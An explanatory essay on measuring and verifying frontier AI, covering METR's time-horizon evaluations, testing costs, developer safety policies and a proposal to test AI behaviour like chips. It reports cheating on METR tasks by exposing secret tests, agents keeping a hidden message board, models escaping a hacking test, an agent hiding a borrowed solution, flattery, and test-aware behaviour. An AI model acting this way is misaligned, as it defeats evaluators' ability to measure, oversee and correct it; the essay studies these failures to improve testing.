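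METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different results. On its standard setup, METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

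| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. With the cheating runs excluded, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting those runs as failures probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

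METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend.

Chip testbenches and AI evaluations both have bugs, but a capable model, unlike a chip design, may find and exploit them. METR therefore has to check whether a model's successes are genuine as well as whether the tasks are hard enough.

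### The longer suite of November 2026

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

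Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. METR had stopped trusting its earlier suite at 16 hours. Longer tasks evidently extended the range that could be measured, at least for a while.

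METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, considering none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### What a year of growth would cost

Suppose a team wants human baselines for 20 tasks of 16 hours each, with three people attempting each task. That would take 20 × 16 × 3 = 960 hours, or about half a person-year.

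If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. To stay equally far ahead of the models, the team then needs 20 tasks of 128 hours each. Baselining them takes 7,680 hours, and each attempt lasts 16 working days. The table compares this with the seven-month doubling time that METR originally measured and the 3.6 months reported in November.

| Horizons double every | Task length after a year | Hours of baselining | Working days per attempt |
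|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 53 hours | 3,150 | 6.6 |
| 4 months | 128 hours | 7,680 | 16 |
| 3.6 months | about 161 hours | about 9,700 | 20 |

These figures leave out the work of designing the tasks, running the model and looking for cheating. They also leave out failed attempts, because METR averages only successful ones. If one attempt in three failed after taking just as long, the hours would go up by half.

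The cost would still be modest for a large company. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, 7,680 hours cost $768,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At the higher rate, one researcher would use $768,000 worth in about 33 days. For a nonprofit with 30 staff, the same bill and the four person-years of work would be a much greater burden.

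Spending more to hire extra people would not shorten an attempt, however, because METR counts a task as long only if people cannot easily split it into independent pieces. If horizons kept doubling every four months for a second year, each task would take 1,024 hours. One attempt would then last 128 working days, or about six months, and horizons would double again before the first person finished.

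### Computing costs in two directions

Running tests on the newest models is also getting more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running the newest frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and generated more text per problem. Over the same period, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year.

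Suppose testing this year's best model costs $1,000. At those rates, testing next year's best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000, while repeating this year's result with a newer, cheaper model would cost $100 to $200. Finding out what the newest model can do therefore gets more expensive every year, even as it gets cheaper to check whether a small model has caught up with last year's frontier.

### Why the effort might not have to grow as fast

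Much of the extra baselining comes from measuring results in hours of human work, which some safety questions don't require. A developer can test whether a model can break into a particular test network by having it try. This requires the same effort whether the attack would take a person a week or a year. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the right tools or instructions.

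Tests whose answers are quick to check help for the same reason. A program can confirm within seconds that code passes its tests or that a formal proof is valid, however long it took to write. The danger is that evaluators will keep choosing whatever is easy to check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has already happened, and that benchmarks with a mechanical pass or fail favour tidy tasks over messy real work. He points to OpenAI's data on its own research, where the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, the most useful new tests are realistic ones that people must grade, and evaluators' effort will shift from timing tasks to grading them.

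Evaluators can also reuse old tests. METR kept 155 of its original 170 tasks in the January suite, about two-thirds of the new total, though it revised some of them. Old tasks let evaluators compare new models with earlier ones, but evaluators can't use a task that every recent model solves to tell which of those models is stronger.

Another option is to measure difficulty without timing anyone. Item-response theory, one of the statistical methods Fithian used, can estimate how hard a task is from which models solve it. A suite built only this way would need no baseliners and could still rank models, but its scores could no longer be expressed in hours of human work.

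AI systems could take over much of the remaining labour of running evaluations. METR already uses language models to flag suspicious runs, although people make the final decision. OpenAI estimated that its agents could monitor a training run without help 79 percent of the time, but could write code for running finished models only 25 percent of the time. Their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

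METR's November result suggests that AI is less suited to designing tests. A model that grades another model may also share its mistakes, much as a reference model can share a chip designer's misreading of the specification. The evidence so far favours using AI for the parts of testing that people can easily check, and having people decide what to test and whether an open-ended answer is good.

### Verification as the scarce resource

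Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheaper to carry out, the bottleneck will be "human verification bandwidth", people's limited capacity to check results and take responsibility for them. They use the term "Measurability Gap" for the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify.

In their account, companies will deploy work they have not checked because it looks plausible and raises measured output. The faults accumulate unnoticed and harm others as well as the company that saved money by not checking. They expect income to shift toward whoever can supply trustworthy test data, proof of where something came from, or insurance against bad outcomes. They recommend that people set the goal, machines carry out the work, and people check the result.

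This argument is theoretical, but chip design partly followed the same pattern until chip makers automated much of the checking too. The bottleneck Catalini and colleagues describe depends on people still doing most of the checking while the rest of the work is automated.

OpenAI's figures suggest how quickly safety work and the use of AI agents can grow. The work its staff recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September 2026, a larger absolute increase than in any of its other major research areas. The median researcher's daily use of agents grew by 62 percent between September and October alone. The comparison is rough because the first figure is measured in weeks of human work and the second in dollars, and because some of the agents were doing safety work.

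### When developers have to test

OpenAI's and Anthropic's early safety policies tied testing to growth in training compute. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time "effective" training compute doubled, a measure that also counts more efficient training methods. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests every time effective compute quadrupled or three months passed, whichever came first. If a new model used 16 times as much effective compute as the last, OpenAI's rule would require four rounds of tests along the way, and Anthropic's compute threshold would require two.

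The shorter interval has a practical advantage because a dangerous ability could emerge in full during a threefold increase, between two of Anthropic's checks. But neither rule set how hard the tests should be, so a developer could comply by running the same suite at every doubling, even after its models had solved most of the tasks.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies typically scheduled evaluations during training, before a model's release and after it. The policies also provided for halting development or deployment if the developer's safeguards were not good enough for the risks found.

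By 2026 the emphasis had moved from counting compute to documenting risk. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers released models and, in some cases, models used only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around the company's oversight. OpenAI still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework.

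### Evaluators inside the company

Testing before release also has limits that harder tasks would not remove. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol noted that future models might appear to behave better only because training had taught them to evade monitoring. METR said a traditional pre-release test could not check for this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had given METR two versions of the model, one without its usual safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire.

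METR had much closer access at Anthropic, where four of its researchers spent 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If they worked full-time, they spent 44 person-weeks, or most of a person-year, on one question about one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them data on training and computing, shared results from unreleased models, and let them interview staff.

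They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR noted that the index behind this estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. The estimate would have been lower if based only on public models, because the newest results came from models Anthropic had not released.

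The finding bears directly on Anthropic's policy. In the newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development), thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra. From her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

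Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from the report. METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish said this evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research.

OpenAI had similar powers over the June report. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR said that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

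Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Unlike an aircraft maker, an AI company still decides whom to let in. Mother Jones calls the arrangement far less independent than bank examination.

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and ISO/PAS 8800 requires the same kind of assurance argument for AI in cars. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to a model's development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as its deployment.

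A safety case requires a developer to explain why its test results are good enough, whereas a compute trigger requires it only to run the tests. In a safety case for GPT-5.6 Sol, a developer citing the 11.3-hour horizon would have to defend counting the cheating runs as failures, or show that its conclusion held even at 270 hours. METR did something like the second when it turned to other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

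Writing a safety case before training continues is harder, because the argument has to cover a model that does not yet exist. The developer can extrapolate from earlier models, which is risky if abilities appear suddenly. Or it can argue that its security and monitoring would contain even a model more capable than expected, but then it has to test those safeguards against a model stronger than any it has.

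## A proposal to test AI behaviour the way chips are tested

The engineer Yoav Hollander proposed testing AI behaviour the way chips are tested. He founded Verisity, the company that sold the *e* language, and later ran the technical side of Cadence's verification division, according to The Org's *Yoav Hollander*. He also led the work on three verification standards, including *e* and Portable Stimulus (Hollander, 2025). He knows the method well, but he also sells it as chief technology officer of Foretellix.

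Hollander's first proposal, in Foretellix's *The V&V method* (June 2025), concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. For example, people would ask an AGI to build and verify a driving system rather than to drive the car itself. That system could not improve itself, every new version would go through the whole verification process again, and people would decide whether to use it. The method works only if the AGI follows the process, accepts a human veto and does not collude with other AIs. He wrote that nobody had solved these problems.

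In 2026 he made a narrower proposal about alignment (getting AI to behave as people intend) in existing models. He called Foretellix's *Coverage-Driven Alignment* "a methodology import argument, not a result". He has used the method on chips and vehicles, but he is reasoning by analogy when he applies it to AI behaviour.

### One cell of the map

The method starts with a coverage map, a list of situations like the one for the memory controller. Hollander's example dimensions are the operation requested, who requested it and the reaction expected. Suppose an engineer chooses these values:

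- **operation:** read a file, change a file, delete data, or publish something outside the company (4)
- **requester:** the company running the AI, the user, or a document that the AI reads while working (3)
- **expected reaction:** do it, ask first, or decline and report the request (3)

This gives 36 combinations, or cells. In one cell, a document asks the AI to publish something and the AI should decline. For example, a company tells its AI agent to finish a coding task and post the results only on an internal channel, but the project's instructions tell contributors to post results on a public website. The agent should post internally and mention the conflict. Foretellix (2026) describes a similar real case in which an OpenAI model followed the project's instructions and published the results.

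Engineers would write many tests for this cell, varying the project, the wording and how late in the task the conflict appears. Checks would cover whether the AI sent anything outside the company and whether it reported the conflict. Engineers would also write training examples. Hollander favours stories in which an AI character reasons through such a conflict. According to Foretellix, Anthropic found that training its Claude models on such stories and on documents about its principles cut misaligned behaviour more than threefold, while demonstrations of good behaviour barely helped. The tests have to differ from the training examples, or a good score could reflect memory.

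Including the expected reaction in the map prevents engineers from testing only cases where the AI should refuse. They also need cases where it should go ahead, because an AI that refused everything would otherwise pass every test.

An AI model can respond differently each time, so one success in a cell is weak evidence that it will succeed again. If it fails on average once in 200 attempts, engineers need about 600 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing 36 cells this way takes 21,600 runs. Varying whether the conflict comes early, midway or late in the task raises the total to 108 cells and 64,800 runs.

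Hollander would start by covering pairs of dimensions and randomising the rest. The largest pair has 12 combinations, so 7,200 well-balanced runs would test every combination in every pair at least 600 times. But a specific combination of values across all four dimensions would get only about 67 runs. If a failure occurred only with that combination, and in one of every 200 such runs, the tests would catch it less than a third of the time.

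A low failure rate can also mislead when many tests haven't been run yet. In one of Hollander's invented examples, an AI acting as a chief executive fails 0.5 percent of tests of whether it misbehaves for profit, but the team has run only 23 percent of the planned tests. In another, an AI assistant fails 1.1 percent of tests involving self-preservation, and the team has run them all. If the team planned 800 tests for each, the chief executive failed one test out of 184, and its true failure rate could be as high as 3 percent, so it could easily be less reliable than the assistant.

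### Returning to the last good version

AI developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. In Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”*, Hollander proposes the following loop:

1. Start from a checkpoint that passed its checks.
2. Write a few training examples for each cell and train on them.
3. Test the model and record the results by cell.
4. If a cell fails, train on the broader area around it and test again.
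5. Do the long-horizon reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for completing long tasks. Then test every cell again.
6. If a cell has got worse, repair it directly if possible. Otherwise return to the checkpoint before step 5, repair the cell there and repeat the reinforcement learning.
7. Decide whether the model is safe enough to release, and hold it back if not.

Whether developers can repair a model after step 5 is an open question. If they can't, they must repeat the most expensive training after each failure, much as chipmakers need a respin after finding a serious bug in first silicon. Hollander suggests splitting the reinforcement learning into phases to catch problems sooner.

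Hollander acknowledges that AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. He adds the map, which lets a team use each failure to find similar ones and records what nobody has tested. His example is a hidden message board that OpenAI's agents ran from early May 2026. OpenAI wiped it in July without knowing it existed, and the agents rebuilt it within days. No checker was looking for one, so Hollander would add the ways agents can communicate to the map as a new dimension. The example also shows a weakness in step 1, since OpenAI could have marked a checkpoint from May or June as good.

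### Who decides the right answer?

Each cell needs a source for its expected reaction. For a processor, that source is a reference model. The nearest equivalents for AI behaviour are documents in which developers describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec.

These documents are prose. For its consumer products, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the principle that "people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information from our models". No program can compute whether an answer satisfies it. The rules about conflicting instructions are more definite. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that ranks OpenAI's own rules and the instructions of developers and users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a detailed commentary, counts five levels. In the publishing example, the company's instruction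 outranks the project document, so most readers would agree on the answer.

Arm's engineers also began with a manual written for people, but its pseudocode was close enough to a program that they could make it run. OpenAI keeps changing its Model Spec, so the right answer to an old test can change. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the spec as a living document.

A clear rule doesn't ensure that the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged this. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which pushed the model toward flattery.

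Guo and Wolfe's tests use a model as the judge. In a sample run shown in *Model Spec Evals*, the software that runs the tests, GPT-5 judged that the much smaller GPT-4o mini had complied 62.2 percent of the time. GPT-5 processed about 33.3 million tokens (short pieces of text) to judge the answers, nearly 130 times the roughly 259,000 that GPT-4o mini processed to produce them.

Hollander counted the public test prompts for each clause of the Model Spec. The general clause on the chain of command had 47. There were none for the clause that best fitted the publishing case, on users who implicitly let a tool or document give instructions, or for the clauses on side effects and on confirming an action that the model can't undo. OpenAI has said that it also tests agents with internal evaluations, so the public count doesn't include everything OpenAI checks.

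### How far to trust a model that judges

A judge's mistakes can change a comparison between models, as happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Claude models generally did worse than OpenAI's o3 at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But in one set of these tests, OpenAI found that the two performed equally well once it allowed for the automatic grader's errors. Anthropic had a Claude-based agent hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models, then assessed them using Claude's summaries and its staff's own reading. METR found that models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, which is another reason for caution about using models as judges.

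A judge's small errors matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of 10,000 runs, and the judge catches 90 percent of the violations but wrongly flags 2 percent of the good runs. The judge then flags 90 violations and 198 good runs, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong.

| | Violations caught | Good runs flagged | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
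| Before a fix (100 violations) | 90 | 198 | 2.9 percent |
| After a fix (10 violations) | 9 | 200 | 2.1 percent |

The fix removed nine-tenths of the violations, but the measured rate fell by only about a quarter, because fewer than a third of the runs flagged before the fix contained real violations. To measure the improvement properly, people would have to read the flagged runs and a sample of the unflagged ones.

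According to the talk *Provably Safe AI*, 300 lines of Python are enough to check a formal mathematical proof. Language models' success rate at proving that existing code met its specification rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. When the models also had to write the code, their success rate ranged from 27 to 82 percent, depending on the programming language. Even a 27 percent success rate is useful, because the checker rejects the failed attempts. Ordinary code with tests is the next easiest to check, although a model can exploit a weak test, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

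Some behaviour is also easy to check by program. In the publishing cell, a program can inspect the network traffic to see whether anything left the company, but a person or a model still has to judge whether the agent described the conflict honestly. Teams can improve their evidence by using programs to check actions where possible and using judges only for the rest.

Hollander also wants the judge to be independent, so that it doesn't share the tested model's mistakes. He recommends using a judge from a different family of models and rewording the material before the judge sees it.

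### From plain mistakes to deception

Hollander is "fairly confident" that the method can find failures that resemble ordinary bugs, and "much less confident" that it can help with strategic deception. He explains the difference with an imaginary medical AI.

| Failure | What the AI does | Does it hide this? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Marks borderline symptoms as resolved because this earns more reward | No, and it doesn't know that this is wrong |
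| Wrong lesson from training | Takes care only when a doctor is present | No |
| Motivated reasoning | Prescribes a needlessly expensive treatment and believes its own justification | Not deliberately |
| Knowing violation | Cuts corners for reward, against its own rules | No |
| Partial hiding | Cuts corners and conceals this where it expects a check | Sometimes |
| Strategic deception | Pursues a hidden goal and adapts to the tests | Yes, systematically |

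The second failure shows what a coverage map can do. Suppose a doctor was present in every severe training case and no mild one. The rules "take care when the case is severe" and "take care when a doctor is present" would then lead to the same behaviour throughout training, so the AI could learn either. A map of severity against the doctor's presence would have four cells, and two would be empty, severe with no doctor and mild with a doctor. Testing a severe case with no doctor would show which rule the AI learned.

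To catch partial hiding, Hollander would test unusual situations that the AI had no reason to prepare for. That stops working if the AI behaves well whenever it recognises a test. A falling rate of new bugs in a chip can mean that few remain or that the tests no longer reach the rest, and for AI Foretellix adds a third possibility, that the model is adapting to the tests. Hollander thinks that most failures seen today are bug-like but that deception may account for most of the risk. Fixing the simpler failures would at least make the remaining explanations easier to tell apart.

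He tentatively compared this scale with Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes how the company tested the two models. One coding agent had found a finished solution in the project's history and used it without mentioning it in its report to the user. Anthropic's automated monitoring had found no long-term strategic deception, but it would also have found none if a model had hidden its deception well enough.

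### Differences from a chip

Specifications for AI behaviour have far more gaps than chip specifications. Hollander (2025), in *Spec bugs*, described a delivery robot that stopped and blocked a wheelchair user from getting onto the pavement. Nobody had written that a robot standing still could be dangerous. He calls cases missing from the written requirements "spec bugs", and says they are obvious once found but impossible to list beforehand.

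His hardest example is an AI that runs a company. Its tests would have to simulate months of business with competitors, regulators and a board, and every kind of business would have its own dimensions. He suggests verifying one kind of business at a time, or organising the map by types of harm, but says this problem "needs much more thinking".

Chip engineers can build a chip from reused blocks, but developers don't build a model's behaviour from separate parts. Retraining a model to fix one cell of the coverage map may change its behaviour in any other, so the loop tests every cell again. Engineers can reuse the tests for the next version, but not the old results. Hollander concluded in his slides that the share of effort spent on verification grows as more of a system becomes AI, because building gets easier and checking gets harder.

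The biggest difference between testing chips and testing models is that a model may recognise a test, whereas a multiplier gives the same product whether or not anyone is checking. According to Hollander's reading of the system card, Fable 5 showed stronger internal signs of knowing that it was under evaluation during coding tasks in training than in normal use. The model would need to be able to tell the two apart to behave worse when it thought nobody was watching, but this finding isn't evidence that it did so.

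A reader on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that against a sufficiently capable deceptive model, the only dimension that matters is whether the situation is a test, which is very hard to vary inside a test. Hollander agreed that testing a finished model is not enough in that case. In his Foretellix reply, he suggested testing earlier versions, because he expects deception to develop gradually. Engineers could run each checkpoint saved during training through pairs of scenarios that differ only in signs of monitoring. If one checkpoint breaks a rule in 2 percent of runs either way, and a later one breaks it in 2 percent of runs with signs of monitoring and 6 percent of runs without them, the engineers would know roughly when the difference appeared.

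Hollander acknowledged that this would fail if deception arrived all at once, or if the early versions could already recognise the scenarios. Engineers could also measure how easily a model can distinguish tests from real use and make the tests more realistic, although better models will notice smaller clues. Neither method would show that a model had no hidden goal. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from a similar position, that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance.

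Another reader thought a company like Anthropic, which tries to give its models good character, would have little need for the map, arguing that experience doesn't make chief executives more ethical. Hollander replied that the tests were meant to find where the character training had failed. I think he is right that a company relying on character still needs to test it, but "good character" gives the judge even less guidance than a list of rules.

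### Harm during testing

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) objected to any system that relies on building a product, testing it and then deciding whether to release it. Korzekwa argued that an AI's behaviour under test is an unreliable guide to its behaviour afterwards, and that a capable AI could do serious harm before release.

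In one of his examples, which involves no intelligence, a researcher was evolving simple digital organisms and wanted to stop them reproducing faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The reproduction rate eventually began to rise anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test environment and stop reproducing there.

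Hollander's loop runs during training, which partly answers the second objection, but the danger remains because the model has to act to take the tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into another company's systems. Simulating a faulty chip has no comparable risk. Hollander thinks coverage helps less with containment, but he proposes a separate guard model that can overrule the main one. He would test the main model with the guard off, then the guard by itself, then both together, because a working guard could hide a decline in the main model.

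Korzekwa allowed that rules like those for product safety could be useful alongside other measures.

### Could engineers prove that an AI is safe?

Some researchers want mathematical proof instead of tests. Dickson's LessWrong post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argued that they were promising too much, because proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a proof tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool checked only for faults in the code. Dickson cited estimates that about half of all Mars missions had failed and that software accounted for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

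His example was a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that it could never produce anything harmful. Predicting harm would require simulating years of a virus's activity in a human body, while in 2022 researchers had managed to simulate 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. He also pointed out that customers could not easily confirm that their machine was the one in the proof.

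A commenter on Dickson's post accused him of attacking a stronger claim than some of the researchers had made. They had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA machine that cannot make listed pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials.

Both sides have a point. The narrower guarantees are more like what chip engineers prove, since someone can write the property down exactly. They could strengthen the security around an AI system, but they would not prove that the AI behaves well. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

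### When repeated correction works

The chip industry's experience partly supports Hollander's loop. Most projects in the 2026 survey needed another manufacturing round, and companies have shipped processors with dozens of known bugs and worked around them. Even after the Pentium's division bug, Intel could still replace the chips and improve its methods. Flattery by an AI model is a similar kind of failure, because people can notice it and the company can replace the model.

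This depends on somebody noticing the failure while it can still be corrected. Strategic deception could keep people from noticing, and correction could come too late if an AI escaped its developer's control or helped someone to cause mass deaths. Chip makers have had no failure of that kind, so we can't infer from their record how many chances an AI company would have to correct its mistakes. Hollander makes a related distinction between safety and security. A failure rate of one in a million may be tolerable when the causes are accidental, but it offers little protection if an adversary can trigger the failure every time. He regards a model that is already misaligned as such an adversary.

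Repeated correction could even make the remaining failures harder to find. The digital organisms evolved to pass their test because the researcher kept removing those that failed it. Hollander has suggested an experiment in which researchers would leave a known gap in the oversight of a model in training, close off the easy ways of cheating one by one, and see whether the remaining cheating became better hidden. This would test whether their detection methods still worked. He warned that the model might only learn to recognise the artificial signs of oversight, in which case the experiment would reveal little about real concealment.
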